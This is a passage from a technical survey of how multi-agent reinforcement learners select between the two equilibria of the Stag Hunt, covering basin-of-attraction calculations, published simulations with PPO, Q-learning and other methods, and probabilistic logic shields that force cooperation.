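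If we plot all starting pairs on a square with sides of length 1, the boundary between the basins is the line x + y = 2p*. When p* is at least one half, this line cuts off a right triangle in the Stag corner with two sides of length 2(1 − p*). Its area, and so the share of starting pairs that reach Stag, is

Stag basin = 2(1 − p*)².

This gives 32% for the running example and 50% for a game with a threshold of one half. When p* is below one half, the triangle is in the Hare corner and the Stag basin is 1 − 2p*². So if the starting probabilities are uniformly random, the risk-dominant equilibrium is always more likely. In the running example, pairs that start this way earn an average of 0.32 × 5 + 0.68 × 2 = 2.96 a round after learning.

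The payoffs affect the basins only through p*. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes a version where hunters share a stag worth 10 and a hare is worth 3, so joint Stag gives each hunter 5, Hare always gives 3, and hunting stag alone gives 0. The threshold p* is again 0.6, so the basins are the same as in the running example.

### How softmax policies bend the boundary

Most agents in deep reinforcement learning don't adjust probabilities directly. Their networks produce a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A change in the scores has little effect on an action whose probability is already close to 0 or 1. The gradient with respect to the scores is also small there, for the same reason. The rate of change in x is therefore proportional to

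[x(1 − x)]² × (y − p*).

The first factor is never negative, so whether x rises or falls still depends on p*. The relative speed of the two agents does change, but this matters only when they start on opposite sides of the threshold. An agent that plays Stag 99% of the time moves away from it very slowly, which gives a partner that plays Stag less often more time to move towards it. The boundary between the basins still passes through the mixed equilibrium, but it now curves into the two corners where one agent always plays Stag and the other always plays Hare. In the running example, numerical integration gives a Stag basin of about 38%, compared with 32% for the straight-line boundary.

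Natural policy gradient, a variant, removes one of the two x(1 − x) factors. This gives the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful strategies spread through a population. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, found a quantity that stays constant as the two strategies evolve and used it to calculate the basins exactly. In a Stag Hunt with a threshold of two thirds, 26.4% of starting pairs reach Stag, compared with 22.2% under the straight-line formula. In the running example, the same method gives 35.5%.

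These formulas don't carry over to larger games. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test that uses the payoffs to certify that a starting point leads to a chosen equilibrium, even if one player at first moves away from it. With two actions, the test identifies the whole basin of attraction, but in experiments on random games, the share it could certify shrank rapidly as the number of actions grew.

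All of these percentages assume that starting probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Designers often initialise a network so that its actions start about equally likely, which makes Stag much harder to reach. If both agents in the running example start with a 40% to 60% probability of playing Stag, both are below the threshold, and exact gradients always take them to Hare. They can reach Stag only if noise in learning carries them across the boundary.

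### The bound of Tang and colleagues

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often policy gradient can find joint Stag. Let ρ be the ratio (R − T)/(P − S), which compares what a player loses by leaving Stag-Stag with what it loses by leaving Hare-Hare. Their Theorem 1 assumes that ρ is between 0 and 1, so that Hare is risk-dominant, and that each agent's starting probability is uniformly random. The probability of reaching Stag-Stag is then at most

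(2ρ + ρ²) / (1 + 2ρ + ρ²).

The theorem's bound follows from the Stag threshold, p* = 1/(1 + ρ). If both agents start with a probability of playing Stag below p*, both gradients are negative. As each agent plays Stag less, the other's gradient becomes more negative, so the pair can't reach Stag. The probability of starting this way is p*², so the probability of success is at most 1 − p*². In the running example, ρ is 2/3, so p* is 0.6 and the bound is 1 − 0.36 = 64%.

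The bound is twice the exact figure of 32% because it rules out only the pairs that start with both agents below the threshold. The remaining 64% consists of 16% in which both start above it and 48% in which they start on opposite sides. Only a third of that 48% reaches Stag, but the bound counts all of it as a possible success. (The published proof also states that both probabilities must rise at the outset for the pair to reach Stag. The pair that started at 90% and 40% is a counterexample, but the inequality used to derive the bound needs only one of them to rise, so the theorem is unaffected.)

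The gap widens as the game gets riskier. The table compares the two figures for several published games, including two from *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*. In those two, the reward is 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging, and hunting alone carries a penalty.

| Game | p* | Exact Stag basin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.60 | 32% | 64% |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer, lone hunter gets −1 | 0.67 | 22% | 56% |
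| Gifting paper, lone hunter gets −2 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 44% |
| Tang and colleagues, lone hunter gets −5 | 0.86 | 4.1% | 27% |
| Gifting paper, lone hunter gets −10 | 0.92 | 1.4% | 16% |
| Tang and colleagues, lone hunter gets −100 | 0.99 | 0.02% | 2% |

For small ρ, the bound is about 2ρ and the exact basin about 2ρ². Tang and colleagues infer from their bound that the number of random restarts needed to find Stag grows at least as fast as 1/ρ. For exact gradients on the probabilities, it grows as 1/ρ². In the last row of the table, that means about 5,200 attempts on average instead of 51. Their PPO runs also rarely reached Stag in games like these, so they propose training on randomly altered rewards instead.

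### Q-learners that remember one round

A Q-learner without memory has the same threshold as a gradient learner but responds to it more abruptly. Once its partner has recently played Stag in more than 60% of rounds, it estimates a higher value for Stag and switches to playing it whenever it isn't exploring. If the agents can see the previous round, they can also learn strategies that depend on what happened in it.

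Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, identified every pair of deterministic strategies on which two Q-learning agents that remember one round can settle. An agent with two possible actions after each of the previous round's four outcomes has 2⁴ = 16 deterministic strategies, so there are 256 pairs. For each pair, they assumed that both agents keep to their strategies, solved for the resulting Q-values, and checked whether those values favour the assumed actions. If they do, neither agent has any reason to change, so the agents can settle on that pair.

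Meylahn and Janssen connect this calculation to learning through a batch version of Q-learning, in which both agents hold their strategies fixed while they collect data and then update at the same time. If the batches are long enough, each agent switches to the best reply to its partner's last strategy. This can leave two agents swapping strategies forever, which they regard as an artefact of updating simultaneously. Any Q-learning method that solves for the correct values and settles on deterministic strategies must settle on one of the batch version's resting points, where neither agent changes its strategy.

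The Stag Hunt has up to sixteen resting pairs, compared with at most three in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In all sixteen, the two agents choose the same action as each other after every outcome of the previous round, but the pairs differ in which action follows each outcome. The next table applies Meylahn and Janssen's conditions to the running example and groups the pairs by how they respond to a joint hunt. Each group has four members because there are two possible mismatches and two ways to respond to each.

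| After joint Hare | After joint Stag | Long-run behavior without mistakes | Resting pairs, γ < 0.5 | γ from 0.5 to 0.67 | γ > 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | Joint Stag | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | Alternates between joint Stag and joint Hare | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hare | Stag | Repeats whichever joint action came first | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hare | Hare | Joint Hare | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **16** | **13** | **10** |

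A higher discount factor therefore removes resting points. The first three it removes are pairs that would stay at joint Hare even though one agent could bring about joint Stag by playing Stag once. One of these pairs consists of an agent that repeats its own last action and a copier. Above γ = 0.5, as the previous section showed, the repeating agent earns more by playing Stag first, so it learns to do so and the pair is no longer a resting point.

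The other three pairs disappear because an agent can exploit them. In these pairs, both agents hunt stag together once after a certain kind of mismatch and then hunt hare for good. But an agent that hunts hare instead of stag after the mismatch can recreate it, and so earn 3 in every round while its partner hunts stag. If γ is above two thirds, the agent prefers this to earning 5 once and 2 in every later round.

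At the usual γ of 0.99, ten pairs remain, and two of them mostly hunt hare. In one, both agents always play Hare. In the other, both are grim triggers, which play Stag only if both did so in the previous round. Without exploration, this pair could hunt stag forever, but a single exploratory Hare ends the cooperation, and it resumes only when both agents happen to explore Stag in the same round. If each agent acts randomly in 10% of rounds, they hunt stag together in only 2.5% of all rounds.

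Some resting points may be much easier to reach than others, and Meylahn and Janssen left the basins of attraction for later work, so the other eight pairs don't imply an 80% chance of cooperation. Four of the eight alternate between Stag and Hare, for an average payoff of 3.5 a round. Meylahn and Janssen classify these as conducive to coordination because they regularly return to joint Stag. The analysis also assumes endless play, so it doesn't include the restart after round 25 or the decline in the value of leading as the end approaches.

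### Guarantees close to an equilibrium

A different line of theory asks whether agents that start close to an equilibrium will reach it. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) studies agents that follow exact gradients in games with several states, where each agent's policy may depend on the current state. The paper proves convergence to any strict equilibrium, meaning one where every deviation makes the deviating player worse off, provided that the agents start within a distance of

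Δ(1 − γ)³ / (8 × n × number of states × total number of actions).

Here n is the number of agents, the total counts every agent's actions, and Δ measures how much worse the best alternative action is at the equilibrium.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the factor (1 − γ)³ shrinks the region covered by the proof as γ rises, but the basin itself need not be smaller for patient agents. In the running example, there is only one state because the agents have no memory, and Δ contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the distance from Stag-Stag that the theorem allows shrinks with the square of 1 − γ. After rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1, as the theorem requires, it guarantees convergence to Stag-Stag if both agents start with a Stag probability of at least 99.74% when γ is 0, and at least 99.99997% when γ is 0.99. The gradient equations show that 60% is enough in both cases.

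Real agents also have to estimate their gradients from the rewards they happen to receive. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) shows that agents using these noisy estimates still converge with high probability if they start close enough to a strict equilibrium and take small enough steps. The probability stays below 1 because an unlucky run of estimates can push the agents out of the equilibrium's basin of attraction from any starting point. In the Stag Hunt, the guarantee applies equally to Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare, so it doesn't show which one the agents will reach.

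*Gradient play in stochastic games* also has a result that makes the bias towards Hare easier to see. In some games, a single function called a potential changes by the same amount as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Independent gradient learners then climb the same surface even though each is following only its own reward. The paper proves that strict equilibria are local peaks of this surface and that fully mixed ones are saddle points. For the running example, a potential is

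5xy − 3x − 3y.

The potential is −1 at Stag-Stag, 0 at Hare-Hare and −1.8 at the mixed equilibrium between them. Hare-Hare is the higher peak, even though it gives each player 3 points less, because the potential reflects only how an agent's change of action affects its own payoff, not its partner's.

### The older dispute over selection

Game theorists argued about which equilibrium to expect in the Stag Hunt long before anyone trained agents on it. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, but Harsanyi dropped that priority from the theory he published in 1995.

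In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann questioned whether players could reach joint Stag even by agreeing to it. In his example, each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who intends to hunt hare gets 8 instead of 7 if the partner hunts stag, and would therefore agree to hunt stag and then hunt hare anyway, so the partner learns nothing from the agreement.

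A hare hunter in the running example has the same reason to make a false promise. It has no such reason in the 2024 version of Chatterji and Acar's game, where Hare always gives the same payoff, so Aumann's objection is much weaker there. The objection matters only for agents that can communicate, and the learners in this section can't.

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme reached risk dominance by a different route, assuming that each player sees the payoffs with a very small private error. Suppose that each player gets θ when both hunt hare, that a player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets θ + 1, and that the other payoffs are as in the running example. The Stag threshold is then (θ + 1)/5.

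1. If θ is above 4, Hare is better whatever the partner does, so a player who observes such a value hunts hare.
2. A player who observes a value just below 4 thinks there is about an even chance that the partner has observed a higher one and will hunt hare. Stag would require near-certainty that the partner will hunt stag, so this player hunts hare too.
3. The same reasoning now applies to slightly lower values, and it continues down to θ = 1.5, where an even chance is just enough to make Stag worthwhile.

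A similar argument starting from very low values of θ, where Stag is always better, shows that players hunt stag when θ is below 1.5. The running example has θ = 2, so both players hunt hare, even if their errors are tiny. The argument assumes that players know the range of possible games and can reason through many steps about what the other will do. Two independent learners trained on one fixed payoff table do neither.

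Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob used much less sophisticated players in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). Members of a population usually switch to whatever does best against the current mix of actions, but each has a small chance of mutating, which means choosing an action at random. With 100 players and the running example's payoffs, about 60 must mutate at once to move the population from Hare to Stag, but only about 40 to move it back. As mutations become rarer, moves to Stag become rarer much faster than moves back to Hare, so the population spends nearly all its time at Hare. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) showed that the same equilibrium is selected in two-action games when players respond to a random sample of past rounds.

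These results favour the same equilibrium as the basin areas do, but they don't describe two learning agents. One reason is population size. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) counts the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium when the players come from two separate populations, and finds that changing their attitude to risk may change which equilibrium survives in the long run. But if each population has a single member who responds to the other's last action, one mistake takes the pair from either equilibrium to a mismatch, and the equilibrium they reach next depends on who adjusts first. The count is one in both directions, so it favours neither equilibrium. Agents that average over many past rounds are closer to Young's players, since only a long run of unusual actions changes their estimates.

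The assumption of rare mutations fits these learners even less well. When mutations are rare, the long run in these models can be far longer than any training run. If each of the 100 players has a 1% chance of mutating to the other action, the chance that 40 do so in the same round is less than one in 10⁵⁰. A Q-learner that explores in 10% of rounds makes mistakes much more often than the theory assumes. A policy gradient agent eventually makes hardly any mistakes, so a pair of such agents that has settled on either equilibrium will probably stay there.

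## Simulations with unmodified learners

In the running example, the theory predicts that two agents that start near an even mix of Stag and Hare will end up hunting hare, because 50% is below the Stag threshold of 60%. PPO agents do this. In other simulations, ordinary learners reach Stag in half of all runs or in nearly all of them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some of these games have a Stag threshold well below 50%.

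### Two PPO agents in the running example

Chatterji and Acar trained pairs of independent PPO agents on the running example as a baseline for their shielded agents. Over the last 50 training episodes, the agents earned an average of 1.99 a round and gave Stag an average probability of 0.01. Both figures are averages over five runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviations are only 0.03 and 0.01. All five pairs must therefore have settled on Hare. A single pair at Stag would have raised the average Stag probability to about 0.2 and the average reward to about 2.6. (The mixed equilibrium also pays 2.6, so an average reward of that size could describe five pairs that mix or one pair in five that cooperates.)

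The reward is slightly below 2 because the agents still tried Stag occasionally. If each does so in one round out of 200, this lowers the reward by about 0.01 per round. Such a pair would hunt stag together only once in 40,000 rounds, or 1,600 episodes. The paper does not report how many episodes the agents trained for in this game, but longer training would have given them very little more experience of hunting stag together.

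The main settings were as follows:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| Rounds collected before each update | 50 (two episodes) |
| Passes over those rounds per update | 10 |
| Clip on the change in an action's probability | 0.1 |
| Learning rate, policy and critic | 0.001 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 |
| Network | two hidden layers of 64 units |

None of these settings does much to help the agents reach Stag. The discount factor doesn't change which action is better for agents that ignore earlier rounds. The entropy coefficient scales a bonus for keeping both actions likely, which designers add to encourage exploration. Here the bonus can't exceed about 0.007 points a round, while Hare earns half a point more than Stag when the other agent plays each action half the time. A larger coefficient wouldn't help either, because the bonus pulls each agent towards playing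 Stag 50% of the time, which is still below the threshold at which Stag becomes the better choice.

The starting policy explains the result better. In new networks, the starting probabilities usually scatter around 50%. If their standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a fairly generous assumption, only about 8% of pairs would start in the basin of attraction of Stag-Stag, compared with 32% if the starting probabilities were evenly spread.

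A pair that starts on the Hare side could still switch to Stag by luck. Stag pays either 5 or −1, so its average over a batch of only 50 rounds varies a lot. At an even mix, Stag looks better than Hare in about one batch in five if an agent credits each choice only with that round's reward, and in about two in five if it credits each choice with the whole return that followed. A batch with unusually many joint hunts pushes both agents toward Stag at once. PPO's clip limits this effect by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about a tenth in one update. An agent at 50% would thus need about two such updates in a row to get past 60%. This could happen occasionally, so a much larger set of runs might well include a few pairs that reached Stag.

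Five runs are too few to show how often pairs end at Hare. If 45% of all pairs reached Stag, all five runs would still end at Hare about 5% of the time. With evenly spread starting policies, this would happen about 15% of the time, so the result doesn't rule those out either. The runs are good evidence that PPO usually fails to reach Stag in this game, but not that it always fails.

A single matrix also can't show how the outcome depends on the threshold p*, because agents that start at 50% should go to Hare whether p* is 0.55 or 0.95. Chatterji and Acar trained Q-learning agents on another game but used only PPO in this one, so their results provide no evidence about Q-learners in the running example.

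### PPO when hunting alone costs more

In a 2021 experiment, Tang and colleagues varied the threshold, but only upwards. Each player got 4 for joint Stag and 1 for joint Hare, and a player who hunted hare while the partner hunted stag got 3. They set the payoff for hunting stag alone at −5, −20, −50 and −100 and ran PPO ten times with each. The agents rarely reached joint Stag, and less often as the penalty grew.

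Against a partner who plays each action half the time, Hare earns 2 on average in all four games. Stag earns −0.5 in the mildest game and −48 in the harshest. The thresholds run from 86% to 99%, so cooperation is much harder to achieve in even the mildest game than in the running example. The gradient calculations predict the agents' failure, which doesn't depend on anything specific to PPO.

Ten runs per game are too few to measure how quickly the chance of success falls. With evenly spread starting policies and exact gradients, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is about 34% at a penalty of −5 and 4% at −20. For the two harshest games it is below 1%. Policies that start near 50% would succeed even less often. The experiment shows that PPO usually fails to reach the better equilibrium in risky games, but the theory is a better guide to the exact rate.

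Tang and colleagues also trained PPO agents on a ten-round version in which each agent saw both players' actions from the previous round. With a payoff of −50 for hunting alone, the trained pair scored 20.00, with no variation. This matches two agents that each earn 1 point a round. Hunting together in every round would have earned them 80. The agents played 512 copies of the game in parallel, which gave 5,120 rounds of data per batch, about a hundred times as much as in Chatterji and Acar's experiment. An unlucky sample is therefore a much less likely explanation for the low score.

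Memory gives agents a chance to lead by example, but leading isn't worthwhile in this game. A leader who hunts stag alone in the first round gets −50 instead of 1, a loss of 51 points. Even if the partner were certain to copy, nine rounds of joint hunting afterwards would gain the leader at most about 26 points at γ = 0.99. In a ten-round version of the running example, the leader would lose only 3 points, and a 12% chance that the partner copies would be enough to break even. Tang and colleagues chose a game where a sensible agent with memory would hunt hare anyway, so their agents' failure is weak evidence about what agents with memory could learn in games where hunting stag alone loses fewer points.

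### Slow and error-prone learners in an easier game

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (*Games*, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its simulated agents coordinate on Stag most often when they learn slowly and sometimes make mistakes. The agents use a much simpler learning rule than PPO and play one long series of rounds without discounting.

Each agent starts with a 50% probability of playing Stag. After every round, it raises the probability of the action it has just played. If that action is K, the update is

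p(K) ← p(K) + α [1 − p(K)] × Π(K) / (R × N).

Here Π(K) is the total reward the agent has earned from K so far, N is the number of rounds played, R is the payoff for joint Stag, and α is the learning rate. The rule never lowers the probability of the action just played. If an agent hunts stag alone before it has taken part in a joint hunt, it gets nothing and its probabilities don't change. After a joint hunt, its total for Stag is positive, so even a failed hunt makes it more likely to hunt stag again.

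In the paper's matrix, Hare always pays the same amount and hunting stag alone pays 0. The payoff for joint Stag varies, and the experiments on learning rates and mistakes concentrate on the case where it is four times the payoff for Hare. The payoffs can then be written as 4 for joint Stag, 1 for Hare and 0 for a lone Stag player. This gives

p* = (1 − 0) / [(4 − 1) + (1 − 0)] = 0.25.

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* describes Hare-Hare as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but in this game Stag-Stag is risk-dominant. Against a partner who plays each action half the time, Stag earns 2 on average and Hare earns 1. More generally, if joint Stag pays k times as much as Hare, p* is 1/k, so Stag is risk-dominant whenever k is above 2. The agents start with a 50% chance of playing Stag, which is twice the threshold p*, so exact gradient learners would reach Stag every time.

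The simulated agents did worse than that at first. With α = 1 and no mistakes, only about half of the 1,000 runs ended at Stag. This is because the first few rounds strongly affect the outcome. There is a 25% chance that both agents play Stag in the opening round, and a single joint hunt raises each agent's probability of playing Stag to 1. But if both keep playing Hare, this probability falls by a quarter every round. After five such rounds it is about 12%, and the chance of a joint hunt has dropped from 25% to 1.4%.

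The paper instead argues that random players hunt stag together once in four rounds, so joint Stag must have four times the payoff of Hare before Stag becomes worthwhile. This misstates the incentives, because a player who has chosen Stag needs only the partner to choose it too. That happens half the time, so twice the payoff of Hare is enough.

Slower learning raised the share of runs that ended at Stag to about 90% when both agents had α = 0.1. At this learning rate, five rounds of joint Hare reduce the probability of playing Stag only from 50% to 44%, so the agents have many more chances to discover the payoff for joint Stag. A pair with only one slow learner (learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2) also reached Stag more often than a pair in which both agents learned at the full rate.

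The paper models mistakes by making an agent play the opposite of its intended action with a fixed probability. With α = 1, error rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best, and higher rates gradually removed the benefit. With α = 0.1, coordination on Stag was high at error rates from 0 to about 0.5. These results are based on the learned probability of intending Stag, but the agents never stop making mistakes, so they play Stag together less often than they intend to. Two agents that always intend Stag but err 25% of the time will hunt together in only 56% of rounds.

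The paper shows that slow learning and mistakes can help, but it does so in a game where the odds already favour Stag. Its title suggests a much broader result than its payoffs can support.

### Seven algorithms in one game

Different studies use different payoffs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the game. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) avoided this problem by running seven methods on the same Stag Hunt, with 30 runs and a budget of 32,000 evaluations for each.

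Shi and colleagues' own method builds on natural evolution strategies (NES). An NES agent tries many slightly different policies, scores them, and shifts the centre of its search towards those that scored well. They added a "marker gene", an opponent that stays fixed for some time so that scores remain comparable while the other population changes. The table gives the average final probability of playing Stag.

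| Method | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NES with marker gene | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Plain NES | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DPG | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimistic gradient method (OGDA) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| LOLA | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Fictitious play | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| PSRO | 0.23 | 0.23 |

OGDA is a gradient method designed to reduce cycling, and LOLA accounts for how the partner will learn. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the partner's average past behavior. PSRO builds a collection of policies by repeatedly adding a best reply to those it already has.

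In the lower four rows, the standard deviations are between 0.42 and 0.50, close to the largest values possible, so almost every run must have ended near 0 or near 1. The averages therefore reflect how many runs ended near each value, not mixed strategies. OGDA's 0.60 means that about 18 of the 30 pairs reached Stag and the rest reached Hare, while PSRO's 0.23 corresponds to 7 pairs reaching Stag. LOLA's two players have different averages, so at least some of its pairs failed to match.

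Plain NES did just as well in this game as NES with the marker gene, although the gene did help in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the difficulty is endless cycling. Thirty runs are too few to rank all the methods. The gap between OGDA and fictitious play is only about four runs and could easily be chance, but the gap between PSRO and plain NES is much too large to be chance.

All seven methods played the same matrix, so a difference in p* can't explain why some always reached Stag and others often did not. But this doesn't show that NES overcomes risk dominance, because a method that tries nearby policies and moves towards the better ones finds the same slope as a gradient learner and so has the same threshold.

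Starting policies are a more likely explanation. If a game's threshold is 0.45, agents that all start very close to 50% would go to Stag every time, while agents with evenly spread starting policies would do so in 60% of runs. Two methods with the same incentives could therefore produce results like those of plain NES and OGDA. Algorithms can only be compared fairly in the Stag Hunt if they all start from the same policies.

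### Agents that weigh losses more heavily

The threshold also depends on how an agent values its payoffs. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates mixed pairs of agents in two-action games. One kind of agent learns to maximise expected reward, like those above. Two other kinds stand in for people and follow prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of choice under risk. One of these knows the payoffs in advance and the other learns them. Both kinds of learner estimate payoffs with Q-learning, but an agent that follows prospect theory picks the action with the highest subjective value, which may not have the highest expected reward.

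In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. With the typical values that Waldner and colleagues give, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

In the running example, these formulas raise the Stag threshold from 60% to about 88%. The figure is nearly the same whether the reference point is 0 or the joint-Hare payoff of 2. Stag-Stag remains an equilibrium, because a player who is certain that the partner will play Stag faces no risk. But if one agent plays Stag only 80% of the time, a standard learner should play Stag too, while a partner that follows prospect theory should play Hare.

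The choice of reference point can matter more in other games. In the matrix with payoffs of 4, 1 and 0, a player with a reference point of 0 never experiences a loss, and the threshold stays at about 26%. If the reference point is 1, the payoff for Hare, hunting stag alone counts as a loss and the threshold rises to about 47%. Waldner and colleagues study several ways of setting the reference point, including ones that change with experience. The payoff table of a Stag Hunt may therefore not be enough to show which equilibrium is easier for such agents to reach.

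### How much the threshold explains

The table below lists the matrices for which the threshold can be compared with the outcome. R, T, P and S mean the same as in the general Stag Hunt table.

| Study | R | T | P | S | p* | Risk-dominant action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Acar | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.60 | Hare | Hare in all five runs |
| Tang and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 1 | −5 | 0.86 | Hare | Stag rarely |
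| Same | 4 | 3 | 1 | −20 | 0.95 | Hare | Stag rarely |
| Same | 4 | 3 | 1 | −50 | 0.98 | Hare | Stag rarely |
| Same | 4 | 3 | 1 | −100 | 0.99 | Hare | Stag rarely |
| *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Neither | Stag in under half of runs at α = 1 |
| Same | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | Stag | Stag in about half of runs at α = 1 and 90% at α = 0.1 |

Different thresholds explain most of the apparent conflict between these studies. PPO fails in games where Hare is risk-dominant, and the slow learners succeed in a game where Stag is risk-dominant. No study here shows ordinary learners reliably reaching Stag from an even start when p* is known to be above one half.

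Games with a threshold of exactly one half are common, and include the matrix that Leibo and colleagues use to define the Stag Hunt. Agents that start at 50% in such a game are on the boundary between the two basins, where the expected gradient is zero. Small differences in starting policies or chance variation in the first batch then determine the outcome. If one algorithm reaches Stag more often than another in such a game, that is weak evidence about how either would do when hunting stag alone is risky.

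The starting policy matters most when the threshold p* is not too far from one half. In the running example, exact gradients take every pair that starts at 50% to Hare, but 32% of pairs would reach Stag if starting policies were evenly spread. When p* is 0.25, every pair that starts at 50% reaches Stag, compared with 87.5% of pairs under evenly spread starting policies. When p* is 0.99, almost no pairs reach Stag unless both agents start out committed to it.

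Mistakes and exploration also have opposite effects in different games. Suppose each agent plays the opposite of its intended action with probability μ. A partner that always intends Hare will then play Stag in a share μ of rounds, so Stag is the better reply if μ is above p*. If p* is 0.25, an error rate just above 0.25 is enough. This fits the finding that error rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best. It doesn't explain why higher rates worked less well, but at rates near 0.5 the agents play almost at random whatever they intend, so they have little reason to intend one action over the other.

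In the running example, the same calculation favours Hare. Stag is the better reply to a partner that intends Hare only if the partner errs more than 60% of the time, but an error rate above 40% is enough to make Hare the better reply to a partner that intends Stag. Random exploration has the same effect when ε is above 0.8. Symmetric errors therefore favour whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant.

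A similar argument applies to the learning rate. An agent that changes slowly averages over many rounds, so luck affects it less and its behaviour follows the expected payoffs more closely. From an even start in the 2026 *Games* study, Stag earns an average of 1 point a round and Hare half a point, counting rounds in which the agent plays the other action as zero, so slow learners drift towards Stag. If joint Stag paid less than twice as much as Hare, Hare would have the higher average and slow learning should make it more likely.

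This suggests that larger batches and smaller steps would make the failure more consistent for PPO in the running example. Faster, noisier learning would probably produce more successes, but only by moving some pairs across the threshold by chance, and it could also move pairs back.

The threshold and the starting policy thus predict which way small, accurate updates will move a pair of learners, but not how often a particular algorithm will depart from that direction. The fast learners in the *Games* study reached Stag only half the time in a game where learners following exact gradients always would, because under their rule one or two early rounds can decide the outcome. PSRO's 23% may be due partly to how the method works, as well as to where it started.

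A better test would keep the algorithm and starting policies the same and move the threshold across one half. In the running example, raising the payoff for hunting alone from −1 to 1 would lower p* from 0.6 to one third. If this account is correct, the same PPO agents should then converge to Stag, and more reliably when they learn more slowly.

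## Simulations that change the rewards or restrict the actions

In the running example, ordinary PPO pairs settle on Hare. A designer who wants them to hunt stag can block Hare, change the rewards to lower the Stag threshold, or train the agents on a different game and then return them to the original. Each approach can produce pairs that hunt stag, but the approaches differ in how much the agents learn, and so in whether the pairs would keep hunting stag without the designer's help.

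### A shield that forbids Hare

A probabilistic logic shield adjusts an agent's action probabilities before the agent acts. Yang, Marra and De Raedt introduced the method for single agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023). Chatterji and Acar extended it to several agents in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The designer writes a rule in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities. The program then calculates how likely each action is to be safe, which here means only that the action complies with the rule. The shield turns the agent's policy π into a new policy π⁺:

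π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

P(safe | s, a) is the probability that action a is safe in situation s. P(safe | s) is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the agent would take each action. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an agent plays each action half the time, and Stag is safe with probability 1 and Hare with probability 0.5. P(safe | s) is then 0.75, so the shield raises the probability of playing Stag to 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or 67%, and lowers the probability of playing Hare to 33%.

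In the Stag Hunt, Chatterji and Acar used a pure shield whose only rule was that hunting hare is unsafe. The probability of being safe is then 1 for Stag and 0 for Hare. If the agent's network gives Stag a probability of x, the formula changes it to x/x = 1, however small x is. Both agents therefore hunted stag in every round from the start of training. Over the last 50 episodes, they earned 5.00 a round and had a cooperation score of 1.00, both with a standard deviation of zero. The unshielded PPO pairs earned 1.99 a round and had a cooperation score of 0.01.

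Those figures follow necessarily from the rule. The cooperation score is the average probability of playing Stag, the only action the pure shield counts as safe. This is a sensible measure for unshielded agents, but for agents that use the pure shield it only confirms that the shield is on.

These agents don't learn anything from the reward for hunting together either. The shield fixes their probability of playing Stag at 1, so they never play Hare and have nothing to compare the reward with. Changing the network's weights can't alter that probability, so the reward part of the policy gradient is zero. Chatterji and Acar add a safety term to the training objective and say that agents with this kind of shield still receive a learning signal. In their printed formula, however, the safety term depends on the shielded policy, which is already perfectly safe, so the term is constant and its gradient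 is zero too. If their code uses the network's own policy instead, the network can learn to avoid Hare, but because of a penalty for breaking the rule.

### Does a shield select an equilibrium?

Chatterji and Acar conclude that shields are effective for equilibrium selection. Their agents did play Stag-Stag, the equilibrium chosen in advance, but a shield can enforce any action equally well, whether or not it belongs to an equilibrium. A rule against Stag would leave each agent with a payoff of 2 per round. The paper's proof that shielded agents are at least as safe as unshielded ones would still apply, because it concerns compliance with the rule, not payoffs.

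In the same paper's public goods game, for example, each player either keeps some money or puts it into a common pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among everyone. When the multiplier averages 0.5, the group gets back only half of what its members contribute, and each contributor gets back even less of their own money. A shield that required contributions still made agents contribute, and average reward fell as more agents were shielded.

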